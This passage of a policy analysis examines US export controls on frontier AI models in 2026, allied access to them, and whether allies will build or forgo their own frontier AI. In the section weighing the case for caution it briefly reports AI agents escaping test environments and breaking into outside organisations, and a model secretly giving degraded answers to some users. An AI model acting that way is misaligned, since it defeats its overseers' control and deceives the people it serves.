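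Britain received no exemption, even though its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped check Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

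The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. A company with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises a similar difficulty, that the letter may restrict potential access to outputs that do not exist yet.

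Allies have reason to care that Washington acted through a letter to one company, which requires no vote in Congress and no consultation with foreign governments. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require licences for every foreigner. A court might eventually have struck the order down, but an ally that had built American models into its hospitals or its army would have lost access to them in the meantime.

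### The British request and the return of access

Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption by 15 June, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington saw "zero chance" of one.

Accounts differ on whether Britain formally asked for an exception. The New York Post's sources said that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had requested one for British citizens and companies, but his spokesman told Politico that the government had made no such request. Both accounts appear in a Russian summary, vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). An American official also told the Post that exemptions would be illogical even for G7 allies. If that was the administration's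 view, no ally could have expected better treatment than Britain.

Other allies complained too. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

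The first exemptions went to American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, many of them among the 500 largest American firms, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use a model that was still closed to the French government. On the same day OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

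Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Mythos 5 was slower to return abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company had restored Mythos to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over other partners, including foreign ones. By then the law no longer required a licence, but an informal understanding between Anthropic and the US government kept foreign partners waiting, and they had no part in negotiating it. It is unclear when allied governments regained access to Mythos 5.

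### Project Glasswing and the Ankara summit

The foreign partners were waiting to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for organisations such as banks, large technology companies and cloud providers. Participants use the model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers can exploit them, so access is most valuable in the first months, before rivals have a similar model.

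NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that allies were worried about access to frontier models, although the official programme would barely mention it. EU institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. American agencies were already testing the model for cyber defence and digital espionage, and in one government test it found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

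Within a few weeks Washington went from blocking all foreigners to supporting wider allied access through Glasswing. European governments wanted more American AI, even as some built their own AI systems for defence. But they had no right to it, because an ally's place in Glasswing depended on both a private company and the US government.

### The request concerning the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to vetted American organisations. For the first time, Britain's AI Security Institute had no chance to test an Anthropic model before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that this was the start of a pattern, and some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent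 assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, Minval Politika reports.

Politico later reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official, quoted by Mint, said Washington wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received them, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic has said it worked with both governments in the weeks before Fable's release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless the American testers had finished first.

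The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not have Anthropic's latest model. He said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before release. The institute tests models by voluntary arrangement with their developers, so it could not compel Anthropic to provide one.

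In October the administration changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan announced the change on 12 October. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

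The public confirmation came from Britain. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' questions about the Telegraph report, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan said he was very confident that testing would resume, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In his speech, he was also to argue that Britain should develop more of its own technology, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

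### Pax Silica

Washington has set more explicit conditions for Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to strengthen AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain were among its first signatories in December 2025. Members can expect technology partnerships, high-tech manufacturing jobs and a place in those supply chains. China has organised a rival group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Pakistan.

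According to Business Standard, the State Department says a country cannot count as a trusted partner if it also participates substantively in initiatives promoting "a competing vision for super intelligence". This condition restricts whom members work with but not which models they may train, so France could in principle comply and still support Mistral, its leading AI company.

The wording leaves a good deal to American judgment. China's organisation is the obvious target, but Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global standards for frontier AI, and Trump has rejected global controls. The administration could therefore call the British plan a competing vision too, though there is no sign that it has.

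Washington also has not shown how it would enforce the condition. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of China's organisation three weeks later. In late October it still belonged to both, and it had a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion involving the American chipmaker Nvidia. Singapore is also considering joining the Chinese organisation.

Chinese companies also offer cheap models that anyone can download, which makes access to American models less valuable as a reward. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects even Japan to use the Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". They are a poorer substitute for Mythos, because China still trails the United States in advanced capabilities.

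### Temporary precaution or preview

The government may have been dealing with dangerous software and relaxed the restrictions once it had taken precautions. Another interpretation is that these events showed allies how the United States would treat them if they had no frontier models of their own. Looking at who had access at each stage helps compare the two interpretations.

| From (2026) | Model | American users | Allied users |
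|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | None |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 organisations | Only foreign staff of approved companies and Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | General public | General public |
| 1 July | Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | Foreign partners still waiting |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations | None, including the UK institute |
| 12 October | Unreleased models | Government testers | UK institute may test again |

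The case for caution is serious. Mayer Brown criticises the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use these models. Unauthorised people had reportedly already gained access to restricted models. Anthropic later admitted that its AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations, and the AI Security Institute published findings on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. Americans also lost access to Fable for 19 days, which would not have happened if the aim had been to favour them over allies.

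Caution explains the timing of the restrictions better than the choice of whom to exclude. The June order treated a British intelligence agency the same as a Russian one, and officials granted the first exceptions to American organisations. Excluding allied users also does nothing to stop a hostile state from stealing the models, which Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told The Guardian the leading AI companies could not prevent.

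The official reason given in September at least explains why Americans get access before allies. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before others learn of the flaws. But allied hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and their defenders have to wait while American defenders make repairs. The stated policy therefore puts allies second even when everyone acts in good faith.

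Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, thinks the delay also harms the United States. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, published ten days after the June order, he argues that Washington should give defensive tools to as many defenders as possible before China has a model like Mythos. He cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind. An allied defender kept waiting for about six weeks, as the institute was in the autumn, would lose between a sixth and nearly half of that time.

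Ferren also argues that foreign governments will not adopt American AI if Washington keeps restricting it without warning. He holds companies responsible too. The day before the order, Anthropic had apologised because Fable was secretly giving worse answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. He would still restrict China's access to advanced American chips, and he accepts limits on dangerous capabilities if the government and the companies set them openly and consistently. The article does not show that any ally had stopped using American models. Britain's conduct in the following months suggests that allies that lose access first lobby to get it back.

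The events of 2026 give little support to a harsher version of the second reading, that Washington will use access to extract concessions. There are no reports that it made demands about Britain's defence budget, trade or own AI programme in return for restoring access, though the Pentagon did ask allies about purchases and public statements in a questionnaire that summer. Pax Silica comes closer, since it makes technology partnerships depend on staying out of rival groups, but Kazakhstan has so far faced no visible penalty for joining both Pax Silica and a rival group.

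The two readings are compatible. Washington probably did act out of concern for security, and it would have the same reason to act again whenever a company produced a more dangerous model, as it did with Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the June order. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace write that access for countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". That is fair for the newest models with strong cyber capabilities, which an ally would most want in a crisis, but an overstatement for ordinary commercial models, which were available to allies for nearly all of 2026.

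Forgoing frontier AI would not have earned an ally better access in June. Britain, which has no frontier developer of its own, lost access to Fable and Mythos on the same day as France.

Some American politicians want to treat close allies differently. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working with a Republican colleague on AI legislation, said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She called for a unified "Western stack" of software, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed her remarks but said he understood why Washington was careful with such powerful tools. He wants the United States to build AI infrastructure in trusted countries,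 and Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training its models. Trump's stated opposition to American data centres abroad could block both.

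## The view that doubt makes allies build their own AI

Several officials and researchers believe that doubt about the United States gives its allies a reason to build their own AI. If they are right, each quarrel over troops or tariffs makes an ally value its own programme more, and so makes it harder to persuade that ally to forgo frontier AI. The strongest part of the argument concerns how long an ally would need to change its mind.

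### Why the choice would be hard to reverse

An ally that stopped training large models would lose its engineers and have little reason to buy chips or build power supplies, so starting again would take years. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that the EU does not expect its first "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, to operate until about mid-2028. It also reports that Noetra, a Japanese project, plans its main robotics model for around fiscal year 2030. Meanwhile, hospitals and factories would grow used to foreign systems, and Brookings expects switching to become more expensive as their data and their workers' skills become tied to one supplier.

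An ally that accepted an American offer in 2027 would therefore have to predict how Washington would behave under the next president. Suppose it sees a 5% chance each year that Washington will cut off its access for a long time (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one cutoff in four years is then about 19%. If recent events raise its estimate to 15% a year, the chance rises to about 48%. The ally might accept those odds if it could rebuild its programme in a month, but perhaps not if rebuilding took four years.

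Some sources support the claim that confidence in the United States has fallen. Brookings writes of "rapidly growing suspicions about American trustworthiness", and the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* links eroding trust in the international order to American retrenchment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* says the trade war and the June restriction on Anthropic's models led Canada to want to manage its dependence. It quotes David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, as saying that his country does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border" (the giant American cloud companies).

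The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, published shortly before an AI summit in India in February 2026, comes closest to making the whole argument. It is about middle powers, states with real economic or military weight other than the United States and China. They can get frontier AI by depending on one of the two superpowers or by building their own. The paper argues that dependence is risky because a superpower could use it for coercion, and says Washington has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. It calls domestic models more secure and recommends that middle powers share the cost of frontier development.

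The conclusion that doubt about Article 5 would lead an ally to reject a promise to forgo frontier AI is an inference from separate claims about dependence, lead times and trust. None of these sources states it, and the European Council on Foreign Relations does not discuss such a promise.

### Canada and Cohere

Canada has put the most money behind a single model developer and has spoken most openly about distrust. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. Without naming anyone, he said Canada would not wait for others to decide the future of AI, least of all "those we don't know or by whom we don't trust", as quoted in Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

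The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), gives several reasons for the investment. Canadians would have more control over sensitive data and more choice of supplier, and they would share in the company's profits. Cohere could develop "far more advanced models". In return, it must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing in the country by 2030. The government will pay in stages, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that "jobs and revenue targets are key", according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. None of the conditions the government listed requires Cohere to reach a particular level of capability.

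Carney had explained the strategic worry more fully on 4 June, when he launched a national AI strategy. In the speech, transcribed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, he said that Canada depends heavily on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services and data storage, and that AI "could be weaponised against us" as payment systems and supply chains have been. For sensitive technology, the government would build in Canada where it could, then work with allies, and buy from abroad only as a last resort. He spoke eight days before Washington restricted Anthropic's models, so the restriction cannot have caused his concern, though it is a very good example of what he feared.

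Other ministers emphasise industry. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called Cohere "a poster child" for state investment and argued that companies in strategic industries need scale to become global champions, according to BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*. A government could hold that view even if it fully trusted the United States.

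Whatever the motive, the investment makes it harder for Canada to promise later to forgo frontier AI. A limit on training could reduce the value of a company in which Canadian taxpayers own shares, and the company would probably lobby against it. In September 2026, leaders of the largest American AI companies called for slower development. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, replied that giants asking to bend competition rules would be "a cartel by any other name", according to BetaKit's *Your must-read Canada Investment Summit summary*.

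Canada supports some international oversight. Carney wants a global body for AI similar to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. In November, Canada and Cohere signed a French-led statement on managing risks and sharing warnings of serious incidents, according to Global News. The statement is voluntary and a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop training at a set level.

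### Programmes in Europe and Asia

The EU has concentrated on computing. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. Brookings reports that the EU and its member states would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

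In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In September 2026, three months after the American restriction, she told the European Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology", and said Europe could gain the most value by using it well. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift. In the same speech, however, she said Europe needed some AI capabilities of its own, particularly for national security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

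By 30 November von der Leyen was more worried. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reports her saying that Europe was behind on frontier models and had to "speed up", because reliance on foreign AI would leave its progress "at the mercy of others". TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* adds that she cited both the American restriction in June and a Chinese proposal in October to control exports of model weights. Of all the official statements, this one most directly connects American conduct with the need for European models, though it also shows that distrust of China contributes to the same policy.

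France has Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. According to Brookings, the company has expanded into computing and into hosting other companies' models, while relying more on Nvidia chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. The largest French announcement was for infrastructure. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of private investment in AI, much of it foreign money for data centres.

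Germany has worked closely with Canada. Both governments support Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. According to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026), they have also promised up to €100 million and C$150 million respectively to LawZero, a Montréal non-profit trying to develop a safer type of advanced AI. LawZero aims to reduce the dangers of AI, whichever country builds it.

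Britain published an AI action plan in January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, and later that year gave a new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to support British companies and research. The prime minister has also pushed for global standards. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to lead other middle powers on AI security.

Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra, and Sony, SoftBank and Honda are among those taking part in its research. It is building models that interpret images and other data for use in robots, factories and transport. South Korea has gone further with general-purpose models. Under its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, the government supports groups of companies that compete to build them. By the Korean science ministry's count, South Korea produced eight notable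 AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Europe, including Britain, produced two, according to the report that von der Leyen received in November.

### What an agreement could still allow

Most of this spending could continue if an ally agreed to forgo frontier AI. Canada's strategy includes C$200 million for AI in health care and C$700 million to give smaller companies access to computing. Neither requires a Canadian model near the frontier. The EU's 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on European supercomputers, don't require a European one either. An agreement would mainly affect companies such as Cohere, Mistral and the Korean groups, which want to train ever larger general-purpose models.

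Data centres are harder to classify because the same chips can run an American model or train a domestic one. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each performed 10^15 useful calculations a second, a modest assumption for this generation of hardware, they could reach Belfield's proposed limit of 10^26 calculations in about six weeks. A fixed limit might therefore restrict a Japanese robotics project that nobody regards as a rival to OpenAI. A limit set some distance behind the best American model would probably not affect it. Under either limit, the ally would still have the chips to break the agreement quickly, which would reassure the ally and worry Washington.

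An ally can also prepare for a cutoff without training a frontier model. During an interruption like the one in June, a hospital needs something that works the same day, and an older model on local computers may be enough. Brookings recommends keeping freely downloadable models for this purpose. Such a fallback would not replace Mythos for finding software flaws. Doubt about American access is therefore a good reason to own computers and keep backup models, but it justifies frontier training only for the few uses where a weaker model is of little help.

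### The Brookings plan for shared capacity

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would control the parts of AI that matter most to them and continue to buy the rest from American and Chinese suppliers. They would aim for enough capacity, and enough freedom to change suppliers, that no foreign government could use their dependence to dictate policy, but they would not try to match either superpower.

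The group would begin with robots and industrial systems, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong in these fields and hard to beat on price, so members would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and defence, where buyers may reject Chinese equipment even if it is cheaper. Members would share the cost of large training runs, computing and testing, but each country would decide how to use the results.

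Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and says existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It proposes covering part of the gap through government purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If governments promised some of that business in advance, AI companies could raise money against the orders, as Airbus did with its early aircraft. By contrast, Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on standards and pilot projects but had little capital and no company responsible for delivering a product.

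Washington might object to a coalition of allies building its own AI. Pax Silica bars its members from joining rival groups, and Brookings fears that the ban could extend to such a coalition, because a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August warns against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China. Brookings also thinks the United States might restrict chips and cloud services, or "use security relationships to discourage participation". Washington would then be using its protection to threaten allies that build AI, whereas Justen imagined protection as a reward for allies that hold back. Brookings wants the coalition's members to prepare by stockpiling chips and using several suppliers, which would make such threats less effective.

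The plan only partly supports the view that allies who doubt US commitments will refuse to forgo frontier AI. Its industrial systems could operate under a limit on the largest general-purpose models, and members would still use American models. Only the shared training runs might exceed the limit. A coalition with its own industrial AI might find such a limit easier to accept than a country with no AI of its own. The European Council on Foreign Relations' proposal that middle powers develop frontier AI together would leave much less room for a deal on limits.

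### What the timing shows

The main objection is that allies wanted their own AI before they fell out with Trump, and for economic reasons. The dates support part of this.

| Period | Announcement | Sum | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2025 | Canada's computing strategy, with a first award to Cohere | C$2bn, including up to C$240m for Cohere | Growth and private investment |
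| January 2025 to 11 June 2026 | EU gigafactories, under InvestAI | €20bn sought | Competitiveness and independence |
| | Canada's AI strategy | C$700m for computing access, C$500m for a growth fund | Wider use of AI, growth, less foreign control |
| From 12 June 2026 | Bids for EU gigafactories | Up to €10bn public, at least €20bn private | Training advanced models in Europe |
| | Canada's stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6bn | Sovereignty, control of data, jobs |

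Canada was already calling its computing strategy "sovereign" in 2024. The Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute capacity* (2024) is dated a month after Trump's election victory, but the government had budgeted for the strategy in April 2024, so distrust of his second administration did not start the programme. In the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024), Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister, presented the award to Cohere as a way to attract private capital.

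Ministers then began to talk more about control. When Canada signed an agreement with Cohere in August 2025, one said sovereign AI could "protect our digital sovereignty" (CP24, 2025). That autumn, another promised to make the company "a Canadian champion" (BetaKit, *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech companies*). In April 2026, Solomon praised Cohere's planned merger with Aleph Alpha on similar grounds (The Wire Report, *'It fits our sovereignty'*, 2026). All this happened before Washington restricted any model, though after the tariffs began.

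The record after June 2026 is mixed. Canada's new stake in Cohere is nearly seven times as large as the 2024 award, and Carney spoke openly of trust when he announced it. In Europe, von der Leyen first played down the need to lead at the frontier and only later cited the restriction as a reason to catch up. The total sought for gigafactories has risen since 2025, but Brookings calculates that the public funding commitment has fallen. A government that had concluded it could no longer rely on American AI would probably spend more of its own money.

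The timing cannot show how large these programmes would have been without the quarrels. AI was becoming more capable and more profitable throughout the period, which would have attracted public money anyway. Washington also encourages some of the spending. The Atlantic Council describes an American export programme that offers to link partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. The most alarmed allies also do not always build the most. South Korea, which restored much of its security relationship with Washington in a deal in November 2025, produced four times as many notable models that year as Europe and Britain together.

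Ministers' explanations may also be unreliable. They may exaggerate the importance of sovereignty because it is a popular reason for subsidising a company. They also have reason to understate their distrust of Washington, since Cohere, Mistral and Noetra all depend on Nvidia for chips or investment.

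## The view that dependence keeps allies out of the race anyway

The same dependence on Nvidia supports the opposite view, that US allies will stay out of the race for frontier AI whether or not they trust Washington. In the mild version of this view, the alliances will outlast Trump, and allies will keep relying on American protection as they have for decades. In the harsher version, trust matters little because Washington can make allies hold back by threatening to cut off their access to American chips and models. Allies have little chance of building a frontier model, and they need those chips and models for almost everything else they do with AI.

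### The case that NATO will last

Charles Kupchan, who worked on Europe in Barack Obama's White House, argues in *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump* (August 2026) that NATO will probably come out of the Trump years intact and with stronger European forces. He grants that Europeans have good reason to wonder whether they can still count on the United States, but he thinks Trump is very unlikely to leave NATO because American interests in Europe have not changed. Russia threatens the alliance's eastern members, US forces use European bases to reach Africa and the Middle East, and transatlantic trade exceeds $2 trillion a year. NATO also has strong support in both parties in Congress.

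Kupchan adds that "Trump's pressure campaign is working". Together with the Russian threat, it got nearly all NATO members to promise to spend 5% of GDP on defense, and German politicians now broadly agree on large military investments. The allies will be more capable partners if the United States stays and better prepared if it leaves. The mood at the Ankara summit in July fits this account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump, Ukraine, and the NATO Summit* describes Trump and the allies, except perhaps Spain, as publicly friendly, within a year of Denmark sending troops to Greenland because of American designs on it.

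He also doubts that Europe could manage alone. New spending will take a decade or more to fill the main military gaps, and the British and French nuclear arsenals are too small to replace the American one. European governments are reluctant to let the EU make decisions about war, and the rise of populist parties makes such a transfer of power even harder. Morgan (2026), in *'Happy vassal' or 'strategic hedging'?*, sees four long-term paths to European autonomy, but the choice among them depends on how much political integration and financial sacrifice voters will accept.

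Events since August partly support Kupchan's view, since the troop cut that allies feared would reach 25,000 now looks closer to 5,000. Other writers doubt that the old relationship will return. Binnendijk and Townsend (2026), in *Europe's no-panic playbook for a radically different US foreign policy*, see a fundamental break in postwar American policy, with deep roots in US history. Martin Erdmann and Michael Rühle, in *Can NATO survive Donald Trump?*, expect the alliance to survive while Europeans keep moving towards independence, which implies that a treaty can last without the trust that went with it. Erdmann was Germany's ambassador to NATO and Rühle worked on its staff, so neither has an obvious reason to want it to fail.

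Kupchan does not discuss AI, and his argument supports an American offer on AI less than it might seem to. If NATO lasts whatever its members do about AI, Washington has no extra protection to offer them in return for forgoing frontier AI. A lasting alliance could make allies less worried about losing access to American models, but every defence treaty was in force when Washington cut off that access in June.

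### How far behind the allies are

The harsher version of this view depends on the size of the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined, including some that are not US treaty allies, such as India and the United Arab Emirates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of scenarios for the continent's future in AI, puts Europe's current share at roughly 5%.

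Allies control even less computing power than they host, because American companies own many of the data centres on their soil. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

A training run at Belfield's proposed limit of 10^26 calculations is no longer very expensive. Suppose an ally rents Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022, for $2 an hour and gets 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second from each (both figures are rough assumptions). The run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, a small part of what Canada has promised Cohere. On the same assumptions, the run of 2 × 10^29 calculations that Belfield thought possible by 2030 would cost about $280 billion. Neither estimate includes salaries or failed experiments.

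A rich ally can therefore afford to reach a fixed limit but probably not to keep up with the leaders, who are also pulling ahead quickly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Mistral Large 4 is one of the strongest models from any allied country. Mistral (2026) released it on 5 November as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. The table gives its score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests of coding, office work, science and general knowledge.

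| Model | Country | Weights | Score, November to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 26 |

The French score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, the Chinese ones from Artificial Analysis' list of open models, and the American ones from a comparison by Google DeepMind. The scores may come from slightly different editions of the index, so a gap of a point or two means little. Artificial Analysis reports that two newer American models, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

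Mistral trails the best Chinese model by 20 points and the best American one in the table by 33. A score of 52 on the index doesn't mean a model is twice as good as one scoring 26, so these gaps don't mean Mistral is less than half as capable. The index also leaves out multilingual ability, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* treats separately and which a ministry in Lisbon might care about more than physics. Mistral is also improving fast, as its earlier Medium 3.5 scores only 5. Even with reasonable allowances for these points, Mistral is not near the frontier.

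### Cheaper training and open models

Allies can download an open model developed by others and train it further for their own purposes, which avoids most of the cost of starting from scratch. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Mistral already offers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside its own models.

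Some capable models have also been surprisingly cheap to train. CNBC put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from late 2025, at $4.6 million, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models*. Such figures usually cover only the final run, but they are still tiny compared with a government's AI budget. Small models have improved as well. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted in *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"* that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters (weights), scored one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion on an older edition of the Intelligence Index.

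This makes it easier to build a useful model than to catch up with the leaders, who can apply the same savings to far more chips. The companies four months behind are also mainly Chinese. An ally that relied on them would depend on Chinese goodwill instead of American control, and Beijing proposed in October to control exports of model weights. Nobody can switch off a model that an ally has already downloaded, but it would be well behind within months.

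Open models would also complicate an agreement. If inspectors counted only the computation an ally did itself, the ally could start from a Chinese model trained far above the limit and improve it without breaking any rules. If they also counted the original training, a university that made small changes to the same model might break the rules.

### What allies could build together

Pooling would help more than cheap training, at least in theory. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's AI data centre capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. South Korea and Canada have announced very large sites that would add 7.6 gigawatts. Together, these would nearly match the world's capacity at the start of 2026, but they would be only about 8% of the 370 gigawatts the forecasters expect worldwide by 2031.

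They also describe a more ambitious policy, under which Europe would reach 15% of the world's total, or about 55 gigawatts. Most of the new capacity would arrive in 2030 and 2031, because large data centres take years to build. Europe would also have to use its place in the chip supply chain to obtain more American chips.

Chinese companies built the Kimi and DeepSeek models in a country that has received about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. A well-run allied project with 10% or 15% could perhaps reach a similar level, some months behind the Americans. But that computing power would be spread over many companies and countries, and American firms would own some of it. Brookings puts the cost of a narrower joint programme at several hundred billion dollars. Governments that won't pool decisions about tanks, as Kupchan describes, may not find it easier to share one national champion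 in AI.

### How pressure could replace trust

Washington could press an ally that tried to develop frontier AI anyway by holding back chips, models or cloud services, much as it once pressed allies to give up nuclear weapons programmes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run about 70% of Europe's cloud, according to the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations. The fund adds that most Europeans consider dependence on Beijing worse than dependence on Washington, so an ally would have few attractive alternatives.

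Under the acceptance formula, an ally accepts when (p1 − p0)V + qA is greater than F. In the invented example with the unreliable patron, doubtful access to American models (qA) was worth 12, so an ally whose own programme is worth only 5 (F) would accept even with no extra protection.

Threatening to shut out an ally that refuses increases the value of accepting. A rises from zero to the full value of American models to that ally, so the offer looks better even though it gives the ally nothing new.

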